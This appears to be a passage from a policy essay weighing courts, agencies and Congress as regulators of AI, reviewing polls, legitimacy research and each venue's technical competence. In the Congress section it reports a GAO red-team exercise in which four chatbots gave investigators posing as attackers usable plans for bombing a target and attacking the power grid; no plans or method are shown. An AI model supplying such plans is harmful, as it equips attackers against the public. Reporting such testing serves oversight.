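Gallup's list of 17 institutions includes the police, the public schools and television news, but no regulatory agency. Gallup's trust question covers the executive branch "headed by the President", so people who answer it are probably thinking of the president. Even a question about "the federal government" may not measure opinion of agencies, because most people who hear that phrase think of Congress, the president or the Supreme Court, according to the National Academy of Public Administration.

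Pollsters who do ask about agencies usually ask about them by name. From February 9 to 11, 2026, YouGov asked 1,063 adult citizens how trustworthy they considered 25 agencies. Only the National Park Service, at 57 percent, and NASA, at 52 percent, had the trust of more than half, according to YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, which write the sort of technical rules that an AI regulator would have to write, had 36 percent and 34 percent.

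Many people had no firm view of the agencies in the YouGov poll. For the Environmental Protection Agency, 39 percent chose the neutral answer or did not know, more than the share who trusted it. YouGov did not ask about the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards for AI. Both are probably less familiar to the public than the agencies in the poll, so a poll about them might mainly measure what people think of government in general.

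Views of agencies also divide by party, but not always in the same direction. In YouGov's poll, 51 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, while 22 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans trusted the Drug Enforcement Administration.

Ratings also shift when the White House changes hands. In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults, 39 percent viewed the Department of Justice favorably, only slightly fewer than the year before. But favorable views had risen 18 points among Republicans, to 51 percent, and had fallen among Democrats. Axios' *Americans' ratings for key federal agencies plunge* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Gallup's ratings, with Republicans mostly rating agencies higher and Democrats rating them lower. The overall ratings of six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration,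 had dropped sharply since 2024.

People have a better opinion of the officials who work in agencies. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes the civil service, polled 1,000 adults from March 31 to April 5, 2026. Hitlin reports in *Steady Opposition* that 65 percent thought civil servants were competent, up from 57 percent a year earlier, and 75 percent called the government wasteful, up from 61 percent. These views are compatible, because a person can think that the staff know their jobs and that the government as a whole spends badly. Hitlin suggests that the administration's criticism of federal workers may have backfired.

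For an unelected venue, the more revealing result may be that 76 percent of respondents, and 78 percent of Republicans, considered a nonpartisan civil service important for democracy. An agency's perceived legitimacy may therefore depend partly on people believing that its staff do not take orders from a party. But Federal News Network's *The public's opinion of civil servants continues to climb* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has removed job protections from nearly 8,000 career employees, and the Supreme Court has allowed the president's firings at the Federal Trade Commission. If the public comes to see the commission as an arm of the president, its ratings may start to swing between the parties, as the Department of Justice's do.

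Trust in what agencies publish is also low. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported by Fortune (2026), majorities had little or no trust in federal information about elections and politics, foreign affairs or the environment. Agencies have to justify their rules with studies and data, so this distrust could hurt them more than it hurts Congress.

### Who people want to govern AI

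*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports one of the first large American surveys of attitudes toward AI, conducted in 2018. Of the 2,000 respondents, 82 percent agreed that AI and robots need careful management, but they disagreed about whom to trust with it. University researchers were the most trusted of the possible developers of AI, though only about half of respondents trusted them at least a fair amount. The survey listed the federal government as one body, alongside state governments, technology companies and international organizations.

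In a February 2026 survey, 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). In both years, 59 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

The totals do not show that Democrats replaced Republicans as the more doubtful party. The share of Democrats who doubted the government rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. Biden was president during the earlier survey and Trump during the later one, so many respondents were probably judging the administration in office rather than the government's general ability to regulate technology.

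People can also doubt that the government will regulate AI well and still think it has the right to. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey from February and March 2026, 65 percent of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53 percent said too little. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara 2026) reports that nearly 8 in 10 voters in a May Fox News poll called federal action on AI rules extremely or very urgent. Since most people also lack confidence in the government, many must want it to regulate AI even though they expect it to do so badly.

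Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to find out what kind of regulation people prefer. In this method, respondents choose between invented options whose features the researchers vary at random. The researchers surveyed 14,239 adults through online panels in December 2025, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

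Each invented option was a proposal for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For each pair, shown side by side, they chose one proposal and rated both from 1 to 7.

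Because the features vary at random, a government proposal is as likely as a company proposal to aim at safety or to apply internationally. If people still choose government proposals more often, they must be reacting to who would develop the rules. If they were asked directly whether governments or companies should make the rules, they might picture strict government rules and lax company rules, and answer based on strictness instead.

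The purpose of the regulation mattered most. People chose roughly 56 percent of safety proposals and 44 percent of innovation proposals, a gap of 12 percentage points. They preferred government over firms, and international over national rules, by about 3 points each.

These figures understate the preferences. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so people's choices there could not show a preference between safety and innovation. Among the pairs that differed, the split works out to about 60 percent for safety and 40 percent for innovation. The same calculation gives about 53 to 47 for government over firms, which is still a narrow lead.

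Government's lead over firms also varied by country and subject. Respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and China preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents from the seven countries taken together preferred government for policing and warfare but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace, which would include software that scores job applicants.

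The preference for government also depended on the order of the questions. It was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third subjects a respondent saw than in the first. Since it averaged only about 3 points, respondents must have been close to indifferent at first. Thinking about policing or warfare may have made them more sympathetic to government, or they may just have settled into a habit of answering. The preference for safety did not depend significantly on the order.

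Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation by companies, matches public preferences least. Their evidence for this is strong on safety but much weaker on government control, though American respondents did lean toward it. They also expect regulation that matches public preferences to win more trust and last longer, but they base this on earlier research and did not test it in their experiment.

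The experiment compared governments with firms and did not distinguish among courts, agencies and legislatures. An American who chose a proposal from "government authorities" might have been thinking of Congress, a federal agency or a state legislature, but probably not a court, because judges do not usually develop regulations. Respondents also did not have to say whether they would accept rules from the side they had rejected, which a measure of perceived legitimacy would need.

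*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND Corporation survey that asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who picked a form of governance, more than half chose a partnership, either between countries or between government and business. The question was more about running AI systems than about making rules for them, and "U.S. Government" was a single option, so the results don't show whether people trust courts, agencies or legislatures more.

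The closest thing to a comparison of venues is a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from December 12 to 15, 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 28 percent wanted the technology industry itself to oversee AI, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The top three are within four points of each other, so no institution has a clear mandate, and neither courts nor federal agencies appear among the reported answers. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* covers a survey in which voters in political battlegrounds strongly favored a new federal agency for AI, but those voters might like a statute just as much.

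No published survey appears to ask the public to compare courts, agencies and Congress as places to decide questions about AI. Gallup's trust question suggests that people generally trust courts more than Congress, but a person who trusts judges to interpret a contract may not trust them to decide how companies should test a chatbot. A better survey would describe the same AI rule to everyone, tell a third of respondents that a court made it, a third that an agency did and a third that Congress did, and ask those who disliked the rule whether they would accept it anyway.

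## Whether people accept a decision because of who made it

Suppose that a court, a federal agency and Congress each order employers to tell job applicants when software scores them. The order is the same in each case, and a recruiter hates it. If she would accept it from the court but fight it if it came from Congress, the choice of venue affects acceptance whatever the order says. The argument that venues differ in this way has four premises:

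1. People have an opinion of an institution that is separate from their opinion of its decisions.
2. That opinion depends on how fair the institution's procedure looks to them.
3. It carries over to decisions they dislike, so people who respect an institution are more willing to accept a loss.
4. It differs between courts, agencies and legislatures.

If any of these is false, the argument fails. A recruiter who judged courts only by who won would have no more reason to accept a ruling than a statute, and one who respected all three institutions equally would not care which of them gave the order. Most of the relevant research in political science is on the US Supreme Court, and only a few experiments have compared institutions.

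### Judging the Court by its rulings

For a long time, most political scientists thought that diffuse support for the Supreme Court hardly depended on its rulings. In 2000, the Court stopped a recount in Florida, making George W. Bush president. Democrats had good reason to be angry, but surveys afterward found little damage to the Court's diffuse support. The usual explanation was that Americans learn early in life to value courts and the rule of law. An unpopular ruling may lower support for a while, but support recovers as memories of the ruling fade and people return to these older values. Researchers call this recovery values-based regeneration.

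*On the Ideological Foundations of Supreme Court Legitimacy in the American Public* (Bartels and Johnston, 2013) reports a national survey in which people considered the Court less legitimate when they saw a greater distance between its politics and their own. In an experiment, dissatisfaction with a single ruling also lowered the Court's legitimacy. Earlier researchers had found little difference between liberals and conservatives, but they had assumed that the Court was conservative and that liberals would therefore be the unhappy ones. Bartels and Johnston thought this approach had missed the influence of politics, because the Court's record at the time was mixed enough for a reasonable person to see it as conservative, moderate or even liberal.

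In *Is the U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy Grounded in Performance Satisfaction and Ideology?*, Gibson and Nelson (2015) concluded that the Court's legitimacy rests mainly on the public's commitment to democratic values and only weakly on ideology or satisfaction with the Court's work. They thought the question was important because a court that loses its authority whenever it displeases people cannot do much to protect unpopular minorities.

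Unwelcome rulings may make people doubt the U.S. Supreme Court's authority, but people who already doubt it may also assume that its rulings go against them. A single survey can't separate these two effects, but interviewing the same people before and after a ruling helps. Dino Christenson and David Glick did this for the 2012 ruling in which Chief Justice John Roberts, a conservative, joined the Court's four liberals to uphold most of President Obama's health insurance law. They reported in 2015 that people who now saw the Court as closer to their own politics thought it more legitimate, and people who saw it as further away thought it less so. The public's average view could still be stable, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

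*Ideology, the Affordable Care Act Ruling, and Supreme Court Legitimacy* (Johnston, Hillygus and Bartels, 2014) also used the health care case to challenge the view that unhappiness with a particular decision does not affect the Court's legitimacy.

### After *Dobbs*

Researchers got a harder test in June 2022, when the Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had established a constitutional right to abortion. In Gibson's data, 63 percent of the public disapproved of the decision, according to UVA Law.

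Gibson had long argued that single rulings do little harm to the Court, but in *Losing Legitimacy* (2024) he wrote that *Dobbs* had produced a "sizeable dent" in the Court's institutional support, perhaps an unprecedented one. His reasons were that many people see abortion as a moral question and that the Court had moved far to the right since 2020.

Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, then checked whether the damage had lasted by comparing five surveys that used the same three questions about diffuse support. In the three surveys from July 2020 to March 2021, about 30 percent of people on average gave no answer that supported the Court. That share was 45 percent in July 2022, just after the ruling, and 41 percent in February 2023. The fall in support since 2020 is too large to be chance, although the small recovery between the last two surveys could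 easily be.

Opinions of *Dobbs* mattered less as time passed. In July 2022, people's opinions of the ruling predicted their support for the Court much more strongly if they had heard a lot about it. By February 2023, this difference had shrunk by about two thirds. Gibson's explanation is that people absorb their reaction to a ruling into a general judgment of the Court's performance, which can outlast their memory of the ruling.

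Gibson did not interview the same people each time, and he had no survey between March 2021 and July 2022. Other events in those sixteen months may have caused part of the decline. He also found signs that support might recover. In February 2023, people who valued the rule of law, liberty and open-mindedness supported the Court much more than others did. Adding these values to his statistical model raised the share of variation in support it explained from 26 to 44 percent. But he had not measured them in July 2022, so he could not tell whether *Dobbs* had ever weakened the link between these values and support for the Court.

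The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Politicians in Robes* (2024) describes a study by Matthew Levendusky and colleagues that used 18 national surveys going back to 2005. The researchers also interviewed a panel of about 1,200 eligible voters in each of three swing states, in eight waves from the 2020 election campaign through 2023. For most of the period studied, a person's party had only a weak effect on whether they saw the Court as legitimate, but in 2022 and 2023 the effect was strong. Democrats now thought that the Court was too mixed up in politics, that Congress should reduce its power, and that justices decided cases by their political beliefs.

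Overall trust in the Court fell from 68 percent in 2019 to 46 percent in 2022. Levendusky's team also concluded that knowledge of the Court and support for democratic values no longer protect it. This is hard to reconcile with Gibson's more hopeful reading of the same values.

Davis and Hitt (2026), in *Supremely Polarizing*, date the change earlier. They combined surveys from 2012 to 2024 that used the same six statements about the Court, and they scored each person's diffuse support from 0 to 1. Democrats and Republicans differed little until 2016. By September 2020, almost two years before *Dobbs*, Democrats scored 0.11 lower. Democrats' scores were a further 0.13 lower in May 2022, after a draft of the opinion leaked, and fell another 0.07 by June.

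Davis and Hitt explain this by comparing voters to sports fans, who forgive a lost game but may give up on a team after many losing seasons. Between 2016 and 2022, Republican senators blocked one Democratic nominee to the Court and confirmed three Republican ones, and the new majority then ruled against Democrats in a series of famous cases. In their view, *Dobbs* was the worst of many losses.

Republicans' diffuse support for the Court did not measurably rise after *Dobbs*, which does not fit a simple theory that people support the Court when they win. Davis and Hitt also followed the same people from May 2022 to April 2024. Diffuse support fell for 632 of 778 Democrats and 375 of 476 Republicans, although most of the changes were modest. Something other than losing must have affected the Republicans, perhaps the general conflict over the Court.

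The Court can also be less popular than most of its rulings. City Journal's *Don’t Judge the Supreme Court by Its Polls* (2026) reports that majorities in a Marquette poll favored 11 of 13 recent rulings, while only 47 percent approved of the Court's work. Many respondents may have learned about some of those rulings from the pollster's questions.

The evidence since 2020 therefore supports a weaker version of the premise. People have an opinion of the Court apart from its latest decision, but a long run of losses can erode that opinion, as Easton expected. The older research could not have detected this effect because it mostly covered years in which each party won some big cases, and experiments that show people only one unwelcome ruling can't detect it either.

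The older view is probably still the better guide for most AI disputes. In 2023, Gibson found no clear connection between opinion of *Dobbs* and support for the Court among people who had heard little about the ruling. The Annenberg researchers found that *Dobbs* and abortion took up 60 percent of the New York Times's Supreme Court coverage in 2022. A ruling on whether training a chatbot is fair use will get far less attention.

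### Whether a fair procedure earns support

Procedural justice is the theory that people accept decisions largely because they judge the procedure fair. The psychologist Tom Tyler did the best-known early research on it, which he described in *Why People Obey the Law* in 1990. He surveyed 1,575 residents of Chicago by telephone and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Many had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Their view of those officials' authority depended more on whether they thought the officials had treated them fairly than on whether they got the result they wanted. They judged fairness partly by whether they could tell their side and whether the official was polite and seemed neutral and honest.

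These findings apply most clearly to people who take part in a case. A rejected applicant who sues an employer might accept defeat more easily if the judge listened to her and explained the ruling. But almost everyone else who hears of the ruling will know nothing about how the judge ran the trial and will have, at most, a general idea of how courts work.

In 1989 Gibson tested the theory on the wider public and found that people's views of the Supreme Court's procedure did little to make them accept a ruling they disliked. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied two years later that fairness works indirectly, because people who consider the procedure fair also consider the Court more legitimate and are therefore more willing to accept its rulings. The surveys fit either account, and also a third, in which people who already like the Court assume that its procedure is fair.

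Gibson and Caldeira (2011), in *Has Legal Realism Damaged the Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court?*, found, using a 2005 survey, that people can be aware that justices' values influence their votes and still consider the Court legitimate. A procedure can therefore seem fair to people even if they don't think judges apply the law mechanically.

People seem to object more when they think a judge has acted as a politician. After the Supreme Court's 2012 health care ruling, news reports claimed that Chief Justice Roberts had changed his vote for political reasons. In Christenson and Glick's study, some people had their second interview before these reports appeared and others after. Because the timing was largely a matter of luck, the comparison was close to an experiment. People interviewed after the reports thought the Court less legitimate.

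This supports the claim that procedure matters, but the public's general idea that a neutral judge applies the law helps courts only while people believe it. By 2023 many Democrats no longer believed it of the Supreme Court, which weakens the case for courts today.

### Accepting an unwanted ruling

Gibson and Caldeira's positivity theory explains how respect for the U.S. Supreme Court could lead people to accept its rulings. People who hear about a ruling usually also see robes, a gavel and a building that resembles a temple. These symbols remind them that judges differ from politicians and are supposed to be fair, which gives those who dislike the ruling a reason to accept it anyway.

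Gibson, Lodge and Woodson (2014), in *Losing but Accepting*, tested this in an online survey of American-born adults, about 1,070 of whom answered each main question. Respondents chose which of three issues mattered most to them and gave their position on it: government monitoring of internet searches without a warrant, sales tax on online purchases, or automatic citizenship for US-born children of foreigners. The researchers then told every respondent that the Supreme Court had ruled against their position. A random half saw this news surrounded by pictures of a gavel, the Court's building and the nine justices in robes, and the other half saw it surrounded by abstract shapes.

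Most people did not accept the ruling. Sixty-nine percent thought there should be an effort to change it, 75 percent would support a constitutional amendment to overturn it, and 68 percent wanted more judges who agreed with them. Removing the justices who had voted against their position was the only measure that a majority, 57 percent, declined to support. These figures probably exaggerate resistance in everyday life, because nobody in the experiment won and everyone had chosen an issue they cared about.

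People with more diffuse support for the Court were more willing to accept the loss. The researchers scored both attitudes from 0 to 1. Allowing for how strongly people felt about the issue and a few other factors, someone with the highest possible support scored 0.38 higher on acceptance than someone with the lowest. That is twice the standard deviation of the acceptance scores. Most people would differ by less, because few are at either extreme.

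The 0.38 is a correlation, since the researchers measured people's support and could not assign it at random. Part of the connection may come from asking nearly the same thing twice, because the usual questions about diffuse support also ask about removing justices.

The researchers randomly showed respondents either symbols of the Court's authority (robes and a gavel) or shapes. On average, the symbols made no difference to whether people accepted the decision. They did matter among the two thirds of respondents who seldom heard news about the Court. In that group, the connection between support for the Court and acceptance was 0.28 for people who saw the shapes and 0.43 for people who saw the symbols. Among people with little support for the Court, the symbols made acceptance less likely. The symbols seem to have strengthened whatever feeling a person already had, which is a weaker effect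 than positivity theory suggests. If that still holds, reminders of the Court's authority may now make many Democrats less willing to accept its rulings.

The experiment supports the claim that respect for an institution helps people accept a loss. It does not show that courts have any advantage over other institutions, because the researchers tested no others. They guessed that people who know little about courts react to an unwelcome ruling much as they would to an unwelcome vote in a legislature.

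### The same decision from different institutions

In *Partisans in Robes* (2014), Stephen Nicholson and Thomas Hansford described survey experiments in which people read about the same decision but were told different things about its source. The experiments varied whether people read that the decision came from the Supreme Court, and whether they learned which party's justices were behind it. Attributing the decision to the Court did little to increase acceptance, and the party label had a larger effect. This is the most direct evidence against the argument that people accept a decision because of the institution that made it, though it dates from before the parties divided over the Court's legitimacy.

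In three national survey experiments reported in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski found that people reacted more negatively when a president achieved a policy through his own powers than when he achieved the same policy through legislation. The difference was largest among people who supported the policy. This is evidence that people care about procedure, because these people were getting the policy they wanted.

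Christenson and Douglas Kriner reached a different conclusion in 2017 from five national survey experiments. They found that Americans did not instinctively reject unilateral presidential action and mostly judged it according to their party and whether they liked the policy. The two sets of findings may be compatible if most people care somewhat about the procedure and much more about the policy it produces. Neither comparison applies directly to agency rulemaking, because a president can sign an order without consulting anyone.

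Scholars of the European Union distinguish three kinds of legitimacy that people may value in a decision-maker. Input legitimacy comes from citizens taking part in elections and public debate, and from leaders responding to their concerns. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the decision-making process, including whether it is transparent and whether officials are accountable. Output legitimacy comes from results, such as a safer or richer society. In these terms, a legislature's main claim to authority is input legitimacy, because voters choose its members. A court's is throughput legitimacy. An agency can claim throughput legitimacy for its public rulemaking and output legitimacy for its experts' knowledge.

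Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, measured how people's views of all three depend on who makes the decision. In April 2019 they recruited unpaid volunteers from a German online panel and kept 572 after removing careless answers. The group was not representative of Germany or Europe, and about 59 percent had a university-level education. Everyone read a short text about how the EU distributes its yearly budget, with the same chart of spending. In one version, EU politicians made the decision, as they do now. In another, an AI system made it alone. In the third, the system proposed a budget that politicians then passed.

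People rated each type of legitimacy on scales from 1 to 5. For input, they rated how far citizens like them could take part in and influence the decision. For throughput, they rated how fair, satisfactory and appropriate the process was. For output, they rated how far the decision would achieve goals such as better transport and environmental protection, and how far they accepted and agreed with it.

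The AI system deciding alone scored lowest on every measure. Compared with politicians, it scored about half a point lower on input and a third of a point lower on throughput. People also rated the budget 0.2 points lower for achieving its goals and were about a third of a point less accepting of it. Since the budget was identical, these last two differences must come from who made it.

The version in which politicians passed the AI system's proposal is more useful for comparing venues. People rated this process about a quarter of a point lower than the current one on input legitimacy, meaning how democratic they thought it was, but they accepted the budget just as readily and considered the procedure just as fair. An unelected body such as an agency may likewise lose little acceptance by being less democratic than a legislature, as long as elected politicians keep the final say. The current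 process scored only 1.9 out of 5 for input legitimacy, which suggests that people can accept decisions from institutions they consider undemocratic.

The experiment is limited as evidence about courts, agencies and legislatures. Handing a budget to a computer is a much bigger change than moving a question from Congress to an agency, and it lowered acceptance by only about a third of a point. So the difference between two human institutions is probably smaller. The AI version was hypothetical, and people may have disliked it partly because it was unfamiliar. The experiment also did not ensure that people opposed the budget, and accepting a budget one doesn't mind is easier than accepting a loss.

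### What is known about courts and agencies

It is well established that people with more diffuse support for the Supreme Court, meaning support for the institution itself rather than for particular rulings, are more likely to accept rulings they dislike. Nicholson and Hansford's results cast doubt on whether people accept a decision more readily when it is attributed to the Court than when it is attributed to another institution.

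Most AI cases never reach the Supreme Court, and less is known about the courts that decide them. In October 2023 the Annenberg researchers found that the public trusted the judiciary as a whole more than the Supreme Court, but that the partisan divide over the Supreme Court was beginning to spread to other courts. A case can also become partisan when the government has a stake in it. Bartels and Kramon (2024) argue that people's support for judicial power depends on whether they belong to the president's party. People may therefore judge a ruling on a president's AI policy by whether the president belongs to their party.

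Political scientists have studied agencies much less than courts, and they have no series of surveys on diffuse support for agencies comparable to the decades of questions about the Supreme Court. Brian Feinstein's *Legitimizing Agencies* (2024) is one of the few experiments on the subject. He found that people considered agency decisions more legitimate when politically insulated experts made them, and that presidential control did not make decisions seem more legitimate. His experiment compared ways of running an agency, not agencies with courts or Congress.

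Procedural justice theory suggests that people may accept an agency's rule more readily than a court's ruling, because anyone may comment on a proposed rule, which gives more people a chance to tell their side. A recruiter who objected to the disclosure rule and received a reasoned answer might accept the final version more readily than if a judge had imposed it in a case she never heard about. But very few people comment on any given rule, and someone who joins a mass letter-writing campaign and sees the agency adopt the rule anyway could conclude that the invitation to comment was a sham. No published experiment appears to have measured how often either reaction occurs, or whether people who lose under an agency's rule accept the outcome more or less readily than people who lose in court.

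## Technical competence

People may accept a decision about AI from a venue that does not understand the technology. Technical competence is the ability to find facts, make a workable rule and revise it, and a venue can be good at one of these and bad at another.

Regulating software that scores job applicants requires finding out what lowers a score, for example whether a gap in work history does. It also requires writing a disclosure rule that covers this software but not a spreadsheet that sorts people by years of experience. If vendors replace the scores with an AI agent that interviews applicants, someone has to notice that a rule about scores no longer covers it. A court can find the facts about one company's software by making the company hand over its records, but no judge can revise the resulting rule until another person sues.

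### Scherer's comparison

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asked which kind of institution was best equipped to deal with AI. He concluded that legislatures should set the goals of regulation, agencies should write the detailed rules, and courts should decide who is responsible after an AI system causes harm.

He wanted legislatures to decide first because voters elect them, although he thought they knew little about technology. How much danger the public should accept, and whether machines should ever make certain military or police decisions, are questions about values. He wanted agencies to fill in the details because they can hire specialists, investigate on their own initiative and act before anyone gets hurt.

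In his view, courts are very good at finding out what happened in one case but poor at finding out what usually happens. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the trial concentrates on that car and the feature that might have prevented the crash. The jury may hear nothing about the crashes the same software avoided. He therefore expected courts to exaggerate the dangers of new technology. Lawyers also choose cases for the likely payout, so lawsuits may cluster around visible uses of AI, such as cars, even if other uses are more dangerous.

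Scherer thought agencies had an advantage in technical competence but not a monopoly on it, since courts and legislatures can also consult experts. He based this on how the institutions work and did not measure whether agencies' rules were better informed than courts' rulings. The advantage depends on whether agencies actually have specialists.

### What courts can find out

A court's strongest tool is discovery, which can uncover how a company designed a product and which safety features it left out. Companies would seldom volunteer this information. The public knows what OpenAI and Microsoft wrote privately about taking readers from newspapers only because publishers sued them.

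Expert witnesses usually have to explain what such records mean, and a judge first decides whether the jury may hear their testimony. The federal test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects. The Court told judges to check that an expert's method is reliable and fits the facts of the case. A judge may ask whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. Since December 2023 the federal rules have explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that the testimony probably meets the standard. Some state courts still use an older test based only on whether the field accepts the method. That test suits AI poorly because the technology is so new that experts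 have not agreed on methods.

In the hiring case, the applicant's computer scientist might feed the software thousands of invented applications that differ in only one feature and compare the scores. A judge would probably allow this test because other experts could repeat it and measure its errors, but would probably exclude an expert who called the software biased after reading only the vendor's marketing material.

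This screening can come too late to help. The families' experts in the Bendectin case eventually failed the test, and more than thirty published studies had found no link between the drug and birth defects. But the manufacturer had stopped selling the drug in 1983, blaming the cost of the lawsuits, and American pharmacies did not have an equivalent until 2013.

The main weakness of courts is that the two sides choose the evidence. Scherer points out that a lawyer with enough money can nearly always find a qualified expert who agrees with the client. A jury that hears one or two experts from each side may not be able to tell whose testimony reflects the science. The *Daubert* test doesn't solve this, because two experts can use sound methods and still disagree. A judge also has to rely on the evidence the parties present, and in *Kadrey v. Meta* the plaintiffs presented none for their best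 argument.

Defenders of courts can reply that an expert witness faces questions from an opposing lawyer who has their own expert, which rarely happens to a witness before Congress. Judges can also appoint neutral experts, although few do. In 1996 the judge overseeing the federal lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported two years later that they had found no good evidence that implants caused diseases of the immune system. By then the manufacturers had promised billions of dollars in settlements and one of them had gone bankrupt. Neutral experts can also be wrong. One wrote a report that led a court in Rimini, Italy, to blame a vaccine for a child's autism.

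Courts make rules slowly, and the rules may conflict for years. Courts might treat an AI system as a product or as a service, and the choice affects whether a victim must prove that the company was careless. If a system learns from its user, courts must also decide when the user's influence relieves the developer of responsibility. Judges in different states can answer these questions differently. One benefit is that other courts can reject a rule that works badly. Scherer thought this gradual correction suited industries that change little but would not suit AI if progress sped up.

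### What agencies can find out

Agencies get technical knowledge from their staff, tests and investigations, and public comments. Unlike judges, their staff can work on one subject "fifty-two weeks a year, year after year", as James Landis, a former dean of Harvard Law School, put it in 1938. Agencies can commission a study without waiting for a dispute, and they can consider everyone a rule affects. A labor agency working on the disclosure rule could test twenty vendors' products, while a court would probably see one. An expert also finds it harder to mislead a staff of specialists than a jury.

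Agencies have trouble hiring experts in a new technology because the only experts may be the people building it, and companies can pay them far more than the government can. Scherer added that AI draws on many fields whose importance changes, so an agency could hire the right people for today's systems and find that they know little about the next ones. Public comments help fill the gap, but the companies with the most data are usually the ones the rule would restrict.

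The best reply is that regulators do not need to know more than developers if the law makes developers prove their models are safe. Manufacturers run most trials of new medicines, and drug regulators check the results. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), an opinion piece by an advocate of stricter rules, recommends placing the same burden of proof on AI developers, with independent testers verifying that a model meets safety standards.

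To amend a rule, an agency normally has to repeat the notice, comments and White House review. This can take years, and the regulated product may be obsolete by then. Agencies can publish voluntary standards and safety information much faster, though neither binds anyone. Congress can also set deadlines. Kornbluh describes a framework by Senator Mark Kelly that would give federal agencies six months to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. She also wants default rules that take effect automatically when an agency misses a deadline, as Congress provided for hazardous waste.

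### What Congress can find out

Members of Congress learn about technology mainly from hearings, their staff and lobbyists. Only members of the relevant committee hear the witnesses, and they have little time. Scherer reports that after the 2012 elections, the Democratic Party's House campaign committee advised new members to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls, about twice the time party leaders expected them to spend on hearings and votes or on meeting constituents. Much of the technical work therefore falls to committee staff, who cover many subjects, and to lobbyists, who know one subject well but want a particular outcome.

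Congress created its own technical office, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972, under a board drawn equally from both parties. The office wrote about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defense, which usually set out options and their likely effects without telling members how to vote. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office, which cost roughly $20 million a year. Critics had complained that it was slow and duplicated other agencies' work. The House also cut its committee staff by about a third that year. The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could revive it by funding it.

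Congress still has some technical help. Its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, set up a science and technology team in 2019. Kornbluh writes that in November 2026 the office reported on investigators who had posed as attackers. Within 12 hours, four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, had each given them usable plans for bombing a target and for attacking the power grid, a finding that few hearings could have produced.

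Defenders of Congress can also argue that members do not need to understand how a scoring model works to decide that applicants deserve to know about it. Congress can let an agency define "score" and take that power back if the agency uses it badly. This argument is weaker than it was in 2016 because judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. To have an agency regulate AI, Congress now has to spell out more of the agency's powers, which takes more technical knowledge.

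### Liability, regulation and what each can miss

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) described mathematically how both courts and regulators can fail. He assumed that a company can spend *x* on precautions, and that spending more lowers the chance *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. The best choice for society is the *x* that minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm.

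If a company is careful only because it fears being sued, it may count less than the full harm. Suppose it spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident causing harm *h*. Victims sue with probability *q*, and the company can't pay more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimizes *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and its assets. If it is sure to be sued and can pay in full, its costs match society's and it takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little.

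A regulator can order a company to take care regardless of its assets, but the regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do. Shavell assumed that the regulator knows only the spread of risks across companies and must set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits a company with average risk, so it demands too much of safer companies and too little of more dangerous ones.

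Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Society's expected harm falls from $100 million to $50 million. That $50 million reduction is more than the precaution costs, so the company should take it.

A company with $2 billion in assets can lose at most $2 billion. Even if victims are certain to sue, a $30 million precaution lowers its expected liability only from $20 million to $10 million, so liability alone doesn't give the company enough financial reason to take it.

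Suppose a regulator thinks the harm would be $4 billion, perhaps because that is the industry average. The regulator calculates a gain of 0.5 percent of $4 billion, or $20 million. Because this is less than the cost, the regulator does not require the precaution.

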